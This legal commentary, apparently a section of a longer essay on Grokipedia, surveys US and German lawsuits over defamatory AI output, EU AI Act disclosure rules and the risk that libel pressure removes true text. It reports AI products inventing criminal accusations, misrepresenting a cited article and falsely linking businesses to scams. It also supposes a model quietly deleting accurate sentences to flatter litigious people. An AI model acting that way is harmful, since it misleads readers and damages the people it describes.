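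Investors who had lost money in a share scam sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that its AI tool had written some of the text and made some of the images in the scammers' advertisements. In March 2026 the judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim. On the same day he dismissed a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements. One reading of the decision, suggested by Goldman (2026) in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, is that Section 230 may protect a model's exact copies of other people's material but not anything new that it writes.

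The judge still dismissed the investors' case in June because federal securities law blocked it. His view of Section 230 comes from one trial court and is based on facts that nobody had yet proved.

### Lawsuits over what a model wrote

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products generated about him between August and October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

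At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't mean Google libelled Starbuck. The judge had to accept as true even the claim by Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. She also declined to rule on Google's warnings about accuracy, because she had no evidence of which warnings readers had seen.

Google made three arguments for dismissal, none of them based on Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that AI companies avoid this defence because, if they can win on other grounds, they don't need to risk a ruling that takes it away.

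A Georgia court did rule for OpenAI on other grounds in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzlement. According to Adams, the decision relied partly on OpenAI's warnings to users, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. xAI might find it harder to rely on warnings, because a "Fact-checked by Grok" label encourages readers to believe the article.

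American public figures also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. When the publisher is a company, the plaintiff must show this about the people responsible for publication, such as the reporter and editor at a newspaper. That could be difficult with a Grokipedia article, which may not have been read by anyone at the company.

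Starbuck answers that he warned people at Google, whose legal department he says received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Complaints about Grokipedia normally go to Grok, as Savage's did, so a court might have to decide whether a complaint to the model counts as notice to the company. The California judge rejected a similar excuse from Meta, writing that it had used software to screen advertisements and could not then claim "it had no idea what was going on". Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. Until a higher court answers that question, anyone libelled by Grokipedia would be wise to write to xAI's lawyers as well as filling in the form.

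Private people and ordinary businesses have an easier task. The media lawyer Bernie Rhodes told The Daily Upside (2025) that they don't have to show intent, and that the rules for AI are the same as for traditional media. Customers of one such business, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric, cancelled their contracts after Google's AI summary falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company is suing for more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026.

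### Germany goes further

German courts have been quicker to treat a model's text as its operator's own speech. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction against Google, whose AI summaries had linked them to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. The summaries used their own words and structure, so they were more than a list of search results.
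2. They made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The first source they cited never mentioned the publishers.
3. The victims couldn't sue the source websites, which had never made the claims. If Google weren't responsible either, nobody would be.

All three points would apply to the Grokipedia article that cited a real piece by Andrew McCarthy as support for the opposite of what McCarthy wrote. The Munich court also made Google prove that factual claims damaging the publishers' reputations were true, whereas American plaintiffs generally have to prove that a statement on a public matter is false. Google could now face a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned statements.

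The decision is open to appeal. But Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same result under different laws. He cites a September 2025 order from Hamburg against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had generated a false claim that the campaign group Campact received public money. He also cites a case from Hamm, where the Federal Court of Justice may now consider the question on appeal.

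Much of an encyclopedia's content falls outside even the German approach. An article that exaggerates the Cybertruck's virtues or gives a slanted history of tariffs libels nobody. Although defamation law can help Savage, it does not entitle readers to a fair article about Musk.

### The European disclosure rule

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated or altered it, whether or not the text harms anyone. The European Commission confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment gave older systems until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to add machine-readable marks, but it didn't delay the disclosure rule for text.

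Publishers don't need the label if their text meets two conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how regulators should read them:

- People with relevant knowledge have examined the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has done so. They must at least have checked the facts.
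- A person or company takes legal responsibility for publication. Its name and contact details should be easy to find.

A spelling check, a quick approval or an automated review isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. The Commission's examples of text that fails include an article that one AI writes and another reviews, with a human correcting only the grammar. The exemption also no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the human has approved the text. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the guidelines the same way. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means.

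On this reading, "Fact-checked by Grok" doesn't qualify Grokipedia for the exemption. The rule covers companies outside the EU if they expect people there to use the text, and xAI publishes on a site that Europeans can read. The label must be clear from the start of the text and identify it as produced by AI. A notice that Grok checked the facts arguably doesn't identify who wrote the text. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

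Text that a company published before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a label. Grokipedia's updates were frozen on that date, so millions of its articles are probably exempt. The exemption shouldn't cover articles that Grok has substantially rewritten since editing resumed in September, if they concern politics, health, science or another matter of public debate.

xAI could avoid the label by having people review its articles, but reviewing six million of them would cost far more than adding a line to each page, so the rule gives the company little reason to hire reviewers. The rule also doesn't require editors to be independent, so xAI could hold the legal responsibility itself and employ editors who answer to Musk. People who want an accountable editor would know whom to complain to, but would have no guarantee that the editor could refuse an order.

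The label may also be lost when a chatbot reuses the text. The Commission says Article 50(4) doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. If a chatbot bases a private answer on Grokipedia, the reader should know that she is talking to an AI, but she may not know that another AI wrote its source.

### Deleting true statements

The threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to remove accurate text as well as libel, because deleting a disputed sentence costs almost nothing and keeping it risks a trial. A model could delete thousands of these sentences a day. Rich people who often sue would get more flattering biographies, and few readers would notice the omissions.

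American libel law makes it hard for public figures to win partly for this reason. A federal appeals court, quoted in a footnote to Adams's ruling, said reporters and commentators need "breathing room" to pursue the truth and judges should end weak cases quickly. Adams found no Delaware authority for making such cases harder to start, so Google must go through at least part of an expensive process, even if it wins.

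The Munich approach carries more of this risk, because a publisher that has to prove its statements may lose over a true one that it can't document. The court also gave less protection to opinions written by a model, since they don't express any person's convictions. But it rejected two of the claims the publishers brought, one of them because the disputed sentence appeared in neither summary.

In *Can AI Libel You?*, the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer consider whether such cases could expose AI companies to many costly lawsuits. xAI could afford the lawyers, but a university that wanted to run a better AI encyclopedia might give up, which would leave Grokipedia with less competition. Miers also worries about sites that host other people's words. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), she said that the guarantee Section 230 once gave them no longer exists. If courts weakened Section 230 further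 in rulings meant for chatbots, Wikipedia could also suffer.

A compromise would make the company liable only if someone told it about the error and it failed to check its sources. The Munich court did not decide whether that would be enough, because the publishers had complained to Google before suing. Such a rule would give an honest publisher time to correct a mistake, but it would not help a business that lost its customers before it learned of the error.

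### Letting the state back in

A law requiring encyclopedias to be fair would carry a different danger. An official would have to decide what was fair, and the government could then demand revisions without owning a publishing house. American courts would probably block such a law. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A requirement that xAI publish replies to Grokipedia articles would face the same objection.

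Musk's company X has already joined a challenge to a narrower California law, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of candidates) when users reported them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that a federal judge struck the law down. The judge relied on Section 230 because the law concerned what users had posted. Musk's lawyers would have more trouble using that argument for articles written by Grok.

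Article 50(4) avoids most of the danger because a regulator can enforce it by asking how a company produced a text, regardless of its content. The exemption is a little riskier because officials must examine a reviewer's work to decide whether the reviewer had relevant knowledge and really engaged with the substance. A government that disliked an encyclopedia could open an inquiry into its review process after every unwelcome article.

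The *Times* undertakings gave the state a smaller role. The minister only held the company to its promises, and didn't choose the editors or read their articles. But the minister could also release the company from those promises, so the independence of two newspapers depended on politicians they covered.
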